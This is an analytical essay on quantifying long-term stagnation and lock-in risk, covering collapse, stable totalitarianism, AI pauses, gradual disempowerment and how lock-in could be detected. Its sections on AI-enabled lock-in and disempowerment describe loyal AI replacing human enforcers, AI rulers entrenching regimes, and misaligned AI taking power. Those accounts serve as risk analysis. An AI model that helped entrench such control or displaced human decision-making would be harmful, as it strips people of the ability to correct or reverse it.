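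Uncertainty about the exit rate also makes long stalls more likely than a typical guess implies. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that the rate is 1% and a 5% chance that it is 0.01% should expect about 4.5% of stalls to last 1,000 years. That is about a thousand times the share in the first row, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.01% case.

A thousand years is still not "never". If the exit rate stays constant and above zero, every stall eventually ends unless extinction comes first.

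### Collapse without recovery

Humanity has gone from the first farms to steam engines once, and it took roughly 10,000 years. If the survivors of a collapse had to repeat all of that at the same pace, their exit rate would be about 0.01% a year. They would probably be much faster, since they would start with domesticated crops, scrap metal, some books and the knowledge that machines are possible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that humanity would probably rebuild even if 99% of people died, which would leave about 80 million. One of his worries is that earlier generations have burned much of the coal that is easy to reach.

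Even a very slow recovery would probably succeed. If the risk of natural extinction is at most 1 in 87,000 a year, survivors would have at most an 11% chance of dying out from natural causes in 10,000 years. That limit is based on a time when humans were few and scattered, so it suits these survivors well. It doesn't account for weapons or engineered diseases that outlast the collapse.

For nuclear war, collapse without recovery may still be a larger danger than extinction. Aird's database quotes an interview in which Ord gave a 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential. It also includes the climate scientist Luke Oman's estimate that the chance of a severe nuclear winter killing everybody is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If both are right, such a war is at least 200 times as likely to end humanity's potential through collapse as through extinction. But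 part of the gap may be because Ord considers extinction more likely than Oman does.

### A plateau without a disaster

Progress could also stop for lack of researchers. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones models a world in which new ideas come from people and the population shrinks forever. Living standards approach a ceiling as the population falls towards zero. Suppose the growth rate of living standards is proportional to the population and starts at 1% a year, while the population falls by 1% a year. The ceiling is then about 2.7 times the starting level. If research also gets harder, so that each 1% advance in technology makes researchers 3% less productive, the ceiling drops to about 1.6 times the starting level.

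This plateau can't last in its original form, because a population of 8 billion that shrinks by 1% a year falls to about 360,000 after 1,000 years. Either births recover or the plateau ends in extinction. MacAskill points out that a single society could restart progress for everyone. A group of one million people growing by 2% a year would reach 8 billion in about 450 years. He worries more that humanity might stall at a dangerous level of technology, knowing how to engineer pandemics but lacking good defences against them.

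AI makes permanent stagnation from a shrinking population less likely, because it can do research without more people being born, and its research capacity is growing far faster than humanity's. Population decline would therefore stop progress only if AI also stopped improving or somebody stopped it.

### A world regime that lasts

A world government could deliberately halt progress. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, divides this route into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to arise, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against rivals, rebels and its own successors. Many such regimes have arisen, but none has come close to completing the other two steps.

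Past regimes give a very rough estimate of the exit rate, the yearly chance that a regime ends. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, the Soviet Union 74, Mao's rule in China 27 and the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia four. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years so far. Across the five regimes, there were four endings in a combined 195 years of rule, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a regime would have about one chance in 800 million of lasting 1,000 years.

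The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), asked whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Foreign armies ended two of the four. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, and leaving out those two endings halves the exit rate to about 1%. The other two regimes might also have ended differently. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that totalitarian governments softened partly because people learned how much better life was in other countries, and under a world government there would be no other countries.

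Caplan also worries that fear of some other catastrophe could lead people to create such a government. In their longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but make the future 5% less valuable at all later times through lasting authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Since 5% is more than 1%, they think the world would do better without that government.

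Their conclusion depends on an exit rate of zero. If the government's control lasted 1,000 years and humanity then had a million years of freedom, the government would reduce the future's value by about 0.005%, and accepting it would be worthwhile. People who face such a choice therefore need to know how they could later dissolve the government. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them.

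### A pause that becomes permanent

A halt to technology could also start as a safety measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a plan for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The researchers consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and don't expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence in time.

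Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. The halt would end when developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

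Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire. One is that a short moratorium turns into a "permaban", either openly or through endless extensions. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Whenever the agreed date arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are far off.

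The same thing could happen even if everyone made consistent plans. Bostrom argues that people who are neither very old nor very ill may have good personal reasons to wait a few decades. If such people always make the decision, then once those decades have passed, a new group will be in charge with its own reasons to wait.

Competition would usually prevent endless delay, so Bostrom thinks the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who pauses. If the leading company stops alone, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government can stop every company in its country for longer. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody could carry on, and the system enforcing it might also drift towards totalitarianism.

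Scher and colleagues agree that narrower pauses would be short. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would delay development by perhaps a couple of years. This is why they want the halt to be global. But a halt that leaves nowhere for development to continue also removes the pressure that would otherwise end it.

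They accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think it is smaller than the risk the world already faces. They also want only a few governments to be able to amend the agreement, which should make it easier to relax as well as to tighten. A ban may also become harder to enforce over time. Bostrom mentions that hardware and algorithms might improve until people can build dangerous AI on consumer machines. That would end the stagnation in one of the least safe ways possible.

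An expiry date would raise the exit rate if governments took it seriously. Suppose a treaty lapses every ten years unless its members renew it. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the exit rate is about 1% a year, and practically no ban lasts 1,000 years. If the chance is 99%, 37% of bans last that long. Bostrom's two mechanisms are reasons to fear the higher chance of renewal, because each new generation of leaders may repeat the reasoning of the last.

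A permanent ban on superintelligence would cause permanent stagnation only if humanity couldn't reach technological maturity without superintelligence, or if governments extended the ban to other important technologies. Otherwise, scientists could keep working with the AI they already had, and might approach technological maturity centuries later. Bostrom doesn't give probabilities for these possibilities.

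### How AI could lower the exit rate

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the strongest case that a future regime could outlast all past ones. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work humans can, would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

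The institution would first have to preserve its goals. People reinterpret constitutions and holy books from one generation to the next, but a computer can copy a file exactly. The institution could keep many copies, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. If ten copies each had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be 1 in 10²⁰. Because written goals leave room for interpretation, the institution could also store entire AI minds that understood what its founders meant. It could restart an old copy at any time and ask whether the current rulers were still following the original plan.

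To enforce their rule, dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or join a revolt. AI systems built to be loyal could do all of these people's work, so a dictator would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The systems could also watch far more people than human police can.

AI could also remove the problem of succession. The deaths of Stalin and Mao each led to a milder government. An AI ruler wouldn't age, and 80,000 Hours adds that a human dictator could instruct an AI to run the army and the surveillance system after the dictator's death and pursue the same goals. Together with control of the whole world, these changes would remove all the ways in which past totalitarian regimes ended.

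Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible. It requires AI that reliably does what its makers want, and an institution with enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger.

The first requirement is a serious obstacle because a regime would have to solve the alignment problem, which Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve for superintelligence. Ten perfect copies of a goal are useless if the AI that reads them pursues something else. The copies protect against random damage, but a mistake in the original would be in all ten. A regime whose AI pursued the wrong goal might lose power to it, and its people might not survive.

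Holden Karnofsky used lock-in as part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He conceded in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that this part was "pretty hand-wavy". It relied on informal notes by Riedel, and the blog *Overcoming Bias* had criticised it. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel co-wrote, fills in much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

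If somebody tries to become a permanent dictator and the technology allows it, 80,000 Hours puts their chance of success at 5%. It expects fierce opposition from other countries and the regime's own citizens, and notes that new technology can help rebels share information.

These objections make lock-in less likely, but they don't justify relying on the historical exit rate of 2% a year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that future regimes will be as fragile as past ones, and a 10% chance that AI lowers their exit rate to 0.01% a year. A regime would then have about a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with one in 800 million at the historical rate.

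But a regime with such capable AI could probably reach technological maturity if it wanted to, so its rule might not count as stagnation. AI therefore raises the rate of permanent stagnation mainly through regimes that use it to keep order while forbidding further progress.

### The published probabilities

Very few people have published a probability for lasting dystopia or stagnation. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In what it calls a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It gave any attempt a 5% chance of success, which implies less than a 20% chance that someone will be able to make an attempt and will do so.

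The table sets these figures beside the forecasts of extinction from the 2022 tournament, all converted to constant yearly rates:

| Source | Event | Stated probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts 1,000 years | 5% in 1,000 years | 0.005% |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | Below 1% in about 100 years | Below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% |
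| Experts | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |

Caplan's rate gives a 0.5% risk of lasting totalitarianism over a century. That looks somewhat lower than the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction, and roughly a tenth or less of the experts' estimate.

The comparison is rough, partly because the tournament's forecasts cover extinction from every cause, while the figures from Caplan and 80,000 Hours cover only one route to stagnation. Those figures leave out unrecovered collapse, a shrinking population and a permanent ban on AI. They also include regimes that would reach technological maturity and so wouldn't be stagnant.

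Another problem is that Caplan's regime only has to last a thousand years, though the older 80,000 Hours profile describes his 5% as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and calls it much too high. If the regime had a 0.1% chance of ending each year after that, it would probably fall within another thousand years. Caplan's figure also doesn't show when in the next thousand years the danger is greatest. He may have expected most of it to come after the technology improved, in which case this year's rate is well below 0.005%.

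Other estimates combine stagnation with extinction. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, whose 2015 figures are in Aird's database, use "infinite impact" to mean either extinction or a collapse without recovery. They gave a 0.005% chance of this from nuclear war within 100 years and 0.5% from an ecological catastrophe. The two dangers on their list most relevant to stagnation were a general collapse of the global system and bad future world government, but they thought nobody could quantify these.

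Aird also lists two yearly figures for the damage that full-scale nuclear war could do to humanity's long-term potential. David Denkenberger got 0.29% a year by multiplying the chance of a war by its likely long-term harm, which he took from a survey of seven researchers, including himself. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. These figures are about 26 and five times the yearly rate of extinction from nuclear war implied by the 2008 expert survey, which was 0.011%. This again suggests that war threatens the future mainly through damage that people survive. But the model measures the average loss of potential, so a high chance of a partial setback can count the same as a small chance of losing everything. The two versions also differ by a factor of about 650 on a separate question, the harm from losing a tenth of the world's food production.

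In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Even odds imply a 0.71% risk of collapse each year, far above every rate in the table. But a civilisation can fall and recover, so his figure is closer to an entry rate than to a rate of permanent stagnation.

### When extinction comes first

A stalled world still faces nuclear war, asteroids and whatever else could kill everyone. If its yearly rate of extinction is k and its exit rate is x, the chance that extinction comes first is

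k / (k + x).

This is the chance that the stagnant world never resumes progress, so it replaces the arbitrary limit of 1,000 years. Ord uses a similar test for dystopias, in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours. A dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe if, when it ends, humanity is much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to fulfil its potential. Otherwise, Ord calls it "a dark age in our story".

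With an entry rate of 0.2% and an extinction rate of 0.01%, both per year, the results are:

| Exit rate per year | Stalls that end in extinction | Yearly rate of permanent stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.018% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 91% | 0.18% |

If a world that is still progressing also has an extinction rate of 0.01%, permanent stagnation is the larger risk in every row except the first. It is the larger risk whenever the entry rate is higher than k + x. Here that means an exit rate below 0.19%, at which stalls would last more than about 500 years on average if extinction didn't interrupt them.

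A future in which humanity never reaches maturity should count only once, as either extinction or stagnation. If progress stops in 2050 and the last people die in a war in the year 7000, that future counts as stagnation, because the stall is what kept humanity from reaching maturity. A forecast of extinction by 2100 would not include it, but an estimate of extinction over the next 10,000 years would, so adding that estimate to the stagnation rate would count it twice.

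The extinction rate also depends on the kind of stall. If a world government eliminated every human-made danger, only natural risks would remain, totaling no more than 1 in 87,000 a year. With an exit rate of 0.01%, about 10% of such stalls would end in extinction instead of 50%, because people would have longer to find a way out. But the surveillance that prevented attacks would probably prevent revolts too. If it cut the exit rate to 0.001%, 53% of these stalls would end in extinction.

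## Why a lock-in is hard to detect while it is happening

Anyone alive can be sure that humanity has not gone extinct, but they can't be as sure that their world isn't locked in, because that depends on what happens in all later years. A society that will never change again looks the same as one that will change in eighty years, until the second one changes. This also makes it very hard to observe the exit rate, which largely determines how common permanent stagnation is.

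### How long the evidence takes

Suppose a single party rules the whole world. If the world is still open, its rule has a 2% chance of ending each year, and if the world is locked in, it has no chance of ending. An open world would get through T years without a reversal with probability 0.98^T, and a locked one certainly would. T quiet years therefore favour lock-in by a factor of

1/0.98^T ≈ e^(0.02T).

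The factor is only 1.2 after ten years and 2.7 after fifty. It reaches 20 after about 150 years, when an open world would have had a 5% chance of staying unchanged for so long. The wait depends heavily on how often an open world would reverse the arrangement:

| Yearly chance of reversal in an open world | Quiet years needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 2% | 148 |
| 1% | 298 |
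| 0.5% | 598 |

Even evidence that is 20 times more likely if a lock-in is happening than if it isn't may not be convincing. Someone who gave lock-in a 5% chance before seeing the evidence would end up at about 51%, and someone who started at 1% would reach only about 17%.

The wait is also longer if nobody knows the reversal rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5% a year, which still averages 2%. After 148 years without a reversal, the evidence for lock-in would be only about 4 to 1, because the arrangement may be one that changes slowly. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 460 years. Telling a permanent lock-in from an arrangement with a yearly reversal rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 years at the same 20 to 1 threshold.

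A lock-in is easier to detect when many places can be watched at once. If ten countries had the same arrangement and each had an independent 2% chance per year of reversing it, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no reversal in 15 years, so 15 years without one would suggest a lock-in. But a world government, the kind of regime whose permanence matters most, provides only one case to watch.

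AI could make the delay more serious. If technology advances as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a regime could acquire the means to make itself permanent long before anyone had strong statistical evidence that it had done so.

### No agreed threshold

The calculation assumes that everyone can recognise a reversal, but people who study lock-in disagree about what would count. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) takes its preferred definition from *AGI and Lock-In*. Under that definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain and events then greatly reduce that uncertainty. MacAskill points out that nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large the reduction must be.

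On this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change dramatically afterwards, but which country won could still shape everything that followed. Someone who looked for lock-in by counting reversals would miss this, and would also misread rulers who remain free to change course but never want to. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have gone otherwise and that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

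He also describes how a lock-in could begin long before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A government that can hold power for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In its first decade, such a government would look like any other with a firm grip on power.

The date a lock-in began may even depend on what happens later. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds lasting AI-enforced institutions on its liberal values, the people who wrote its constitution will have helped to lock those values in. If it loses, they probably won't have. Nobody in 1787 could have told which would happen by studying the constitution more closely.

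The post *what is lock in*, by the group Formation Research, gives a more measurable definition. It counts a feature as locked in if it stays the same, within set error bounds, over a long interval. The Great Wall of China qualifies, even though some of its bricks are no longer where the builders put them. The researchers plan to choose the bounds separately for each study. That is sensible for a wall, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether values have stayed the same. If a country keeps its parliament but moves most decisions elsewhere, observers could disagree about whether its government still exists in the same form. After a year's work on the subject, the group's founder conceded in *Here Are The Pathways* that a precise definition "remains extremely hard to operationalise".

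### Losing influence while life improves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. A state that depends on its citizens has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

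AI could remove the second reason. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens, like one that lives on oil revenue. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and countries would face similar pressure from other countries.

Trying to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. If AI took most jobs, the state could share out the profits, but citizens would depend on the state for their income, and it would no longer need their taxes.

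The milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, would be especially hard to notice. The economy would grow quickly, crime would fall and public services would improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Most of today's government statistics would show a society doing well.

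*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams outperform people working alone, but their output no longer reflects human values, important work could drift away from those values while still being credited to people. The study distinguishes the loss of autonomy it found in individual users from the more permanent, society-wide kind, so it isn't evidence that the society-wide kind has started.

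According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Researchers could try to measure how much influence people have today, but no survey can observe whether they could ever recover it, so that has to be forecast.

People can also lose influence over outcomes that remain possible. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) distinguishes between outcomes that are still possible and those a person can bring about through their own actions. For example, a town might still be able to get a new bus route, but only if the AI that plans the network happens to propose one. A list of possible outcomes would not show that the residents had lost almost all their influence.

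### Observers inside the system

People would have to judge the system with minds it had helped to form. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If AI produced most news, entertainment and companionship, people might come to want what AI-run institutions already provided, and would then report that those institutions served them well. The researchers concede that many of the systems they want to monitor have no outside reference point for comparison.

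A dictator with advanced AI could go much further. Forethought expects that most new minds will eventually be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents or rulers may gain similar control over the preferences of human children. A ruler could then have a population that sincerely approved of the regime and did not need to be watched. People in such a society would report the same contentment in an opinion poll as people in a very good one.

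In a less complete lock-in, the evidence could exist but never become public. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments could use AI to predict unrest and prevent it. Historians might then be unable to tell whether decades without a major protest meant that people had been satisfied or powerless.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. He says that in *Gradual Disempowerment*, feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour makes depositors empty a healthy bank. Fear of losing control to AI could cause serious conflict long before control is lost.

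This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, and if Jedlička is right, it would be much less quiet than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But people need leverage to resist effectively. Strikers have it because their employer needs their work, and AI would remove that dependence. Resistance would therefore be most likely to work early on, when there is the least evidence that anything irreversible is happening.

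### An experiment on narrowing opinion

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested one small part of this process, whether people and language models reinforce each other's opinions. Developers train models on what people write, people absorb opinions from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write.

They began with a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making their own noisy measurements and also hears the AI's summary of what everyone believes. People treat that summary as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. The group becomes ever more confident in a false answer if

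(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise it finds the truth. With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1, which means giving the other side's stated confidence a tenth of its face value. This doesn't make false consensus inevitable in a population of millions, because people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger crowd.

Next, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on four topics, taken from an online debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert. The same language model played the authority, which only summarised their own views. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. In one case, opinions that had started in two opposing camps were tightly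 bunched after 200 rounds.

This shows that the mechanism can work, but copies of one model may agree with each other more readily than people do. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, which in real life might have changed some of their minds.

The third part used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from them and arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the trunk. They scored users' messages as more diverse if two concepts picked at random from the messages tended to be far apart on the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

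They first tested whether diversity fell over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then looked at the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If the feedback loop was real, a version trained on more recent human writing should make diversity fall faster. On the main measure, the trend did bend downwards by a statistically significant amount after each of the three switches.

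Other ways of measuring diversity gave weaker results, and one measure pointed slightly upwards for one of the switches. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the result didn't come from different people joining the site. All six measures pointed downwards for this group, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure wasn't one of them.

The data don't show that anybody's beliefs changed, because users could mention a narrower range of ideas while disagreeing about them more than before. The study also didn't observe the full loop. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities as well as its training data, so people may have started using it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. They suggest randomised experiments, for example with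 a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

The study is even further from showing lock-in. It didn't test whether the narrower range of ideas contained more false ones or whether diversity would recover, and a year is very short compared with the 150 years in the earlier calculation. Falling diversity is also an ambiguous sign, because in the mathematical model people come to agree both when they lock in a mistake and when they find the right answer.

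### Four indicators in East Germany

If waiting to see whether an arrangement lasts would take too long, one could look for signs that a reversal has become less likely. The arrangement may be harder to reverse, power may change hands less often, people's values may be less diverse, and people may be less able to leave. East Germany is a useful test of all four signs because it looked permanent shortly before it collapsed.

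In January 1989, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, vowed that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in a hundred years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Berlin Wall Will Stand 100 Years, Honecker Vows*. The Wall opened that November. According to Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1989*, the country had seemed stable to most people at the start of the year, although its run-down factories and polluted air and water pointed to economic disaster. It had also been gaining recognition abroad, and Country Studies describes Honecker's state visit to France in January 1988 as a sign that its long isolation was over.

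Klüger and Blanchflower (2024) date Honecker's rule of East Germany from 3 May 1971 to 18 October 1989. Before it ended, the ruling party had replaced its leader only once since 1950. Leaving the country had been very difficult since the government sealed the border in Berlin overnight in August 1961.

Public opinion in East Germany looked uniform in May 1989, when officials announced that nearly 99% of voters in local elections had backed the single approved list. Many people privately disliked the regime but hid it, so neither its critics nor its rulers knew how many opposed it. Open opposition could therefore grow very quickly once people stopped being afraid to show it. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern use a survey of 1,300 residents of Leipzig and find that political discontent was a major reason people joined the many protests there. But the survey dates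 from 1990, when people could answer freely.

Reversal also looked prohibitively difficult, because the regime had a large secret police force and Soviet troops were stationed in the country. That difficulty depended on decisions in Moscow, and it fell sharply when the Soviet leadership chose not to use force.

So in early 1989 all four indicators wrongly suggested a lock-in. The ability to leave improved first, when Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September. On 1 November, under popular pressure, the East German government again let people travel to Czechoslovakia without a visa, and many went straight to the West German embassy in Prague. The Wall opened eight days later, so this indicator gave only weeks of warning that the order was about to end.

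Counting the years without a reversal would have been less misleading. By January 1989, East Germany had gone 39 years without one, which was only 2.2 times as likely if the country was locked in as if it had a 2% chance of reversal each year.

One failed regime can show that the indicators give false alarms, but not how often they would detect a real lock-in. Most of them would probably miss gradual disempowerment. Voters could replace their leaders every few years, travel freely and disagree widely while AI systems that nobody could do without made the important decisions. Of the four indicators, only the cost of reversal would clearly reveal the problem, and only if somebody measured it.

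### Measuring the cost of going back

The most direct way to measure how hard a change is to reverse is to try reversing a small part of it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills when they hand work to AI, and predicts that the skills return slowly after the AI is gone. It recommends "fire drills", in which people regularly work without AI. In the model, when the AI was very capable, people who did a fifth of their tasks without it kept 92% more capability than people who did none without it.

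A government department could run such a drill for a week each year and record how much of its normal work it managed. A fall from 80% to 20% over five years would be a much earlier warning than a century without a reversal. Early warning matters because institutions may lose their skills quickly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in its simulations that they lose 8% of their capacity each year, which would halve it in about eight years. That figure comes from studies of outsourcing and skill loss, not from governments run with AI.

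But a drill tests only one department at a time. Going without AI everywhere at once could be far harder, just as a power cut is harder for a whole country to survive than for one factory. A government that had locked in its power would also be unlikely to permit a drill that could end that power.

*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar test for AI models, measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse a model's settled preference. It predicts that beyond some point in a model's development, such reversals will increasingly damage its other abilities. This is a prediction, not a result, and a model that is hard to retrain could still be easy to switch off.

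Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could show a trend within a few years, but nobody knows what level would be dangerous. For example, humans might still be able to take back control of corporate decisions when AI makes 60% of them, or they might have lost that ability at 30%.

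Some complex systems recover more slowly from small shocks before they tip into a different state, which gives a statistical warning of the change. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) calls for similar warning signs for concentrations of power. But according to Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023), studies that looked for such signals before economic shocks have had varying success. Researchers also have far fewer past global lock-ins to learn from than economic crashes.

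### A lock-in that may already have begun

A hazard rate applies only while the event hasn't happened yet. For extinction, everyone knows that this condition holds. For lock-in nobody does, so an estimate needs a second number, the probability π that the world is already locked in. If h is the yearly rate at which an open world becomes locked, the probability of being locked in T years from now is

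π + (1 − π)(1 − e^(−hT)).

If π is 5% and h is 0.1% a year, the cumulative probability of a lock-in after a century is 14%, compared with 9.5% if the world is certainly still open now. The 5% belongs in the cumulative total but not in this year's rate, because it is the chance that a lock-in has already happened. The chance that one begins this year is (1 − π)h, or 0.095%.

Only part of π counts towards permanent stagnation, because many lock-ins would be harmless or would still allow technology to advance. If one in five lock-ins would stop humanity from reaching technological maturity, π adds one percentage point to the cumulative risk of stagnation.

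Humanity's survival since 1945 rules out very high extinction rates, but 81 years without a recognised lock-in don't rule out high lock-in rates, because people may take longer than that to recognise one. If recognition takes 150 years, nobody would yet have recognised a lock-in that began since 1945, however often lock-ins occurred. The chance that one had started by now would be 56% at a rate of 1% a year and 8% at 0.1%, but the observed count would be zero at either rate.

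A visible reversal shows that an arrangement wasn't locked in. The end of the Cold War showed this for the division of Europe, and any new lock-in of Europe's political order must have begun after it. But we can infer little from it about whether other arrangements, such as humanity's treatment of animals or its dependence on computers, are reversible.

Each year that passes without extinction or a reversal of the current arrangement is a reason to lower the estimated rate of extinction but raise π, the probability that the arrangement is locked in. If π starts at 5%, and an arrangement that is not locked in has a 2% chance of being reversed each year, π should be about 13% after fifty years without a reversal.

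Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of π, the chance that a lock-in is already under way. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi judge a lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but they don't separate lock-ins that may have already begun from those still to come. Forecasters could give π separately from the chance that a lock-in begins in the coming year, and say how large a reversal would change their minds. Otherwise, a forecaster who thinks the world is probably already stuck could give a very low chance of lock-in for the coming year, and readers would mistake it for optimism.

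## Whether the total rate is rising

Before 1945, humanity had no technology that could plausibly have killed everyone, so the yearly risk from technology has risen at least once. People disagree about how it has changed since then and how it will change in the future. Most published estimates cover a single year or century, so they can't show a trend. To find one, researchers must either compare estimates for different periods or explain how technology changes the risk.

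### Four possible shapes

The simplest possibility is a constant rate, like the 0.1% a year that the Stern Review assumed. A constant rate would make sense if new dangers and new defences roughly cancelled out.

The rate could instead keep rising as technology advances. Each decade brings new ways to cause a catastrophe and puts old ones within reach of more people, as in Sotos's model of biotechnology. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilisation would certainly destroy itself if its power kept growing and its wisdom didn't.

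Sagan hoped that the yearly risk would rise and then fall. He imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves, and that the prudent ones set limits and pass safely through a "time of perils". Toby Ord holds a similar view and calls the dangerous period "the precipice".

Most of the risk could also be concentrated in one transition, especially the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom leans towards this view because he judges the other risks before advanced AI to be low by comparison.

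The invented examples below all start with a rate of 0.1% a year:

| Shape | Risk over 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.5% | 37% |
| Rising by 1% a year | 16% | practically zero |
| Hump: 0.1% for 200 years, then 0.001% | 9.5% | 81% |
| Spike: one transition with a 10% risk and a 1% chance of arriving each year | 6.3% | 90% |

The shape makes little difference to the next few years, but over a thousand years it matters far more than the starting rate.

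### Ord's two centuries

Ord has put the total existential risk at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put it at about 1 in 6 for the present century. As constant yearly rates, these are 0.01% and 0.18%, an 18-fold rise. But nearly all of the earlier risk must have come after 1945. If it is spread over the 55 years to 2000, the earlier rate becomes 0.018% a year and the rise is tenfold.

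A large part of the 1 in 6 comes from AI. Ord gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, for a combined risk of 10%. Without that 10%, his figures imply a risk of about 7.4% for the century, or 0.077% a year. That is still four times the rate for 1945–2000, so his figures would imply a rise even if superintelligence were impossible. Much of the remaining risk comes from engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30.

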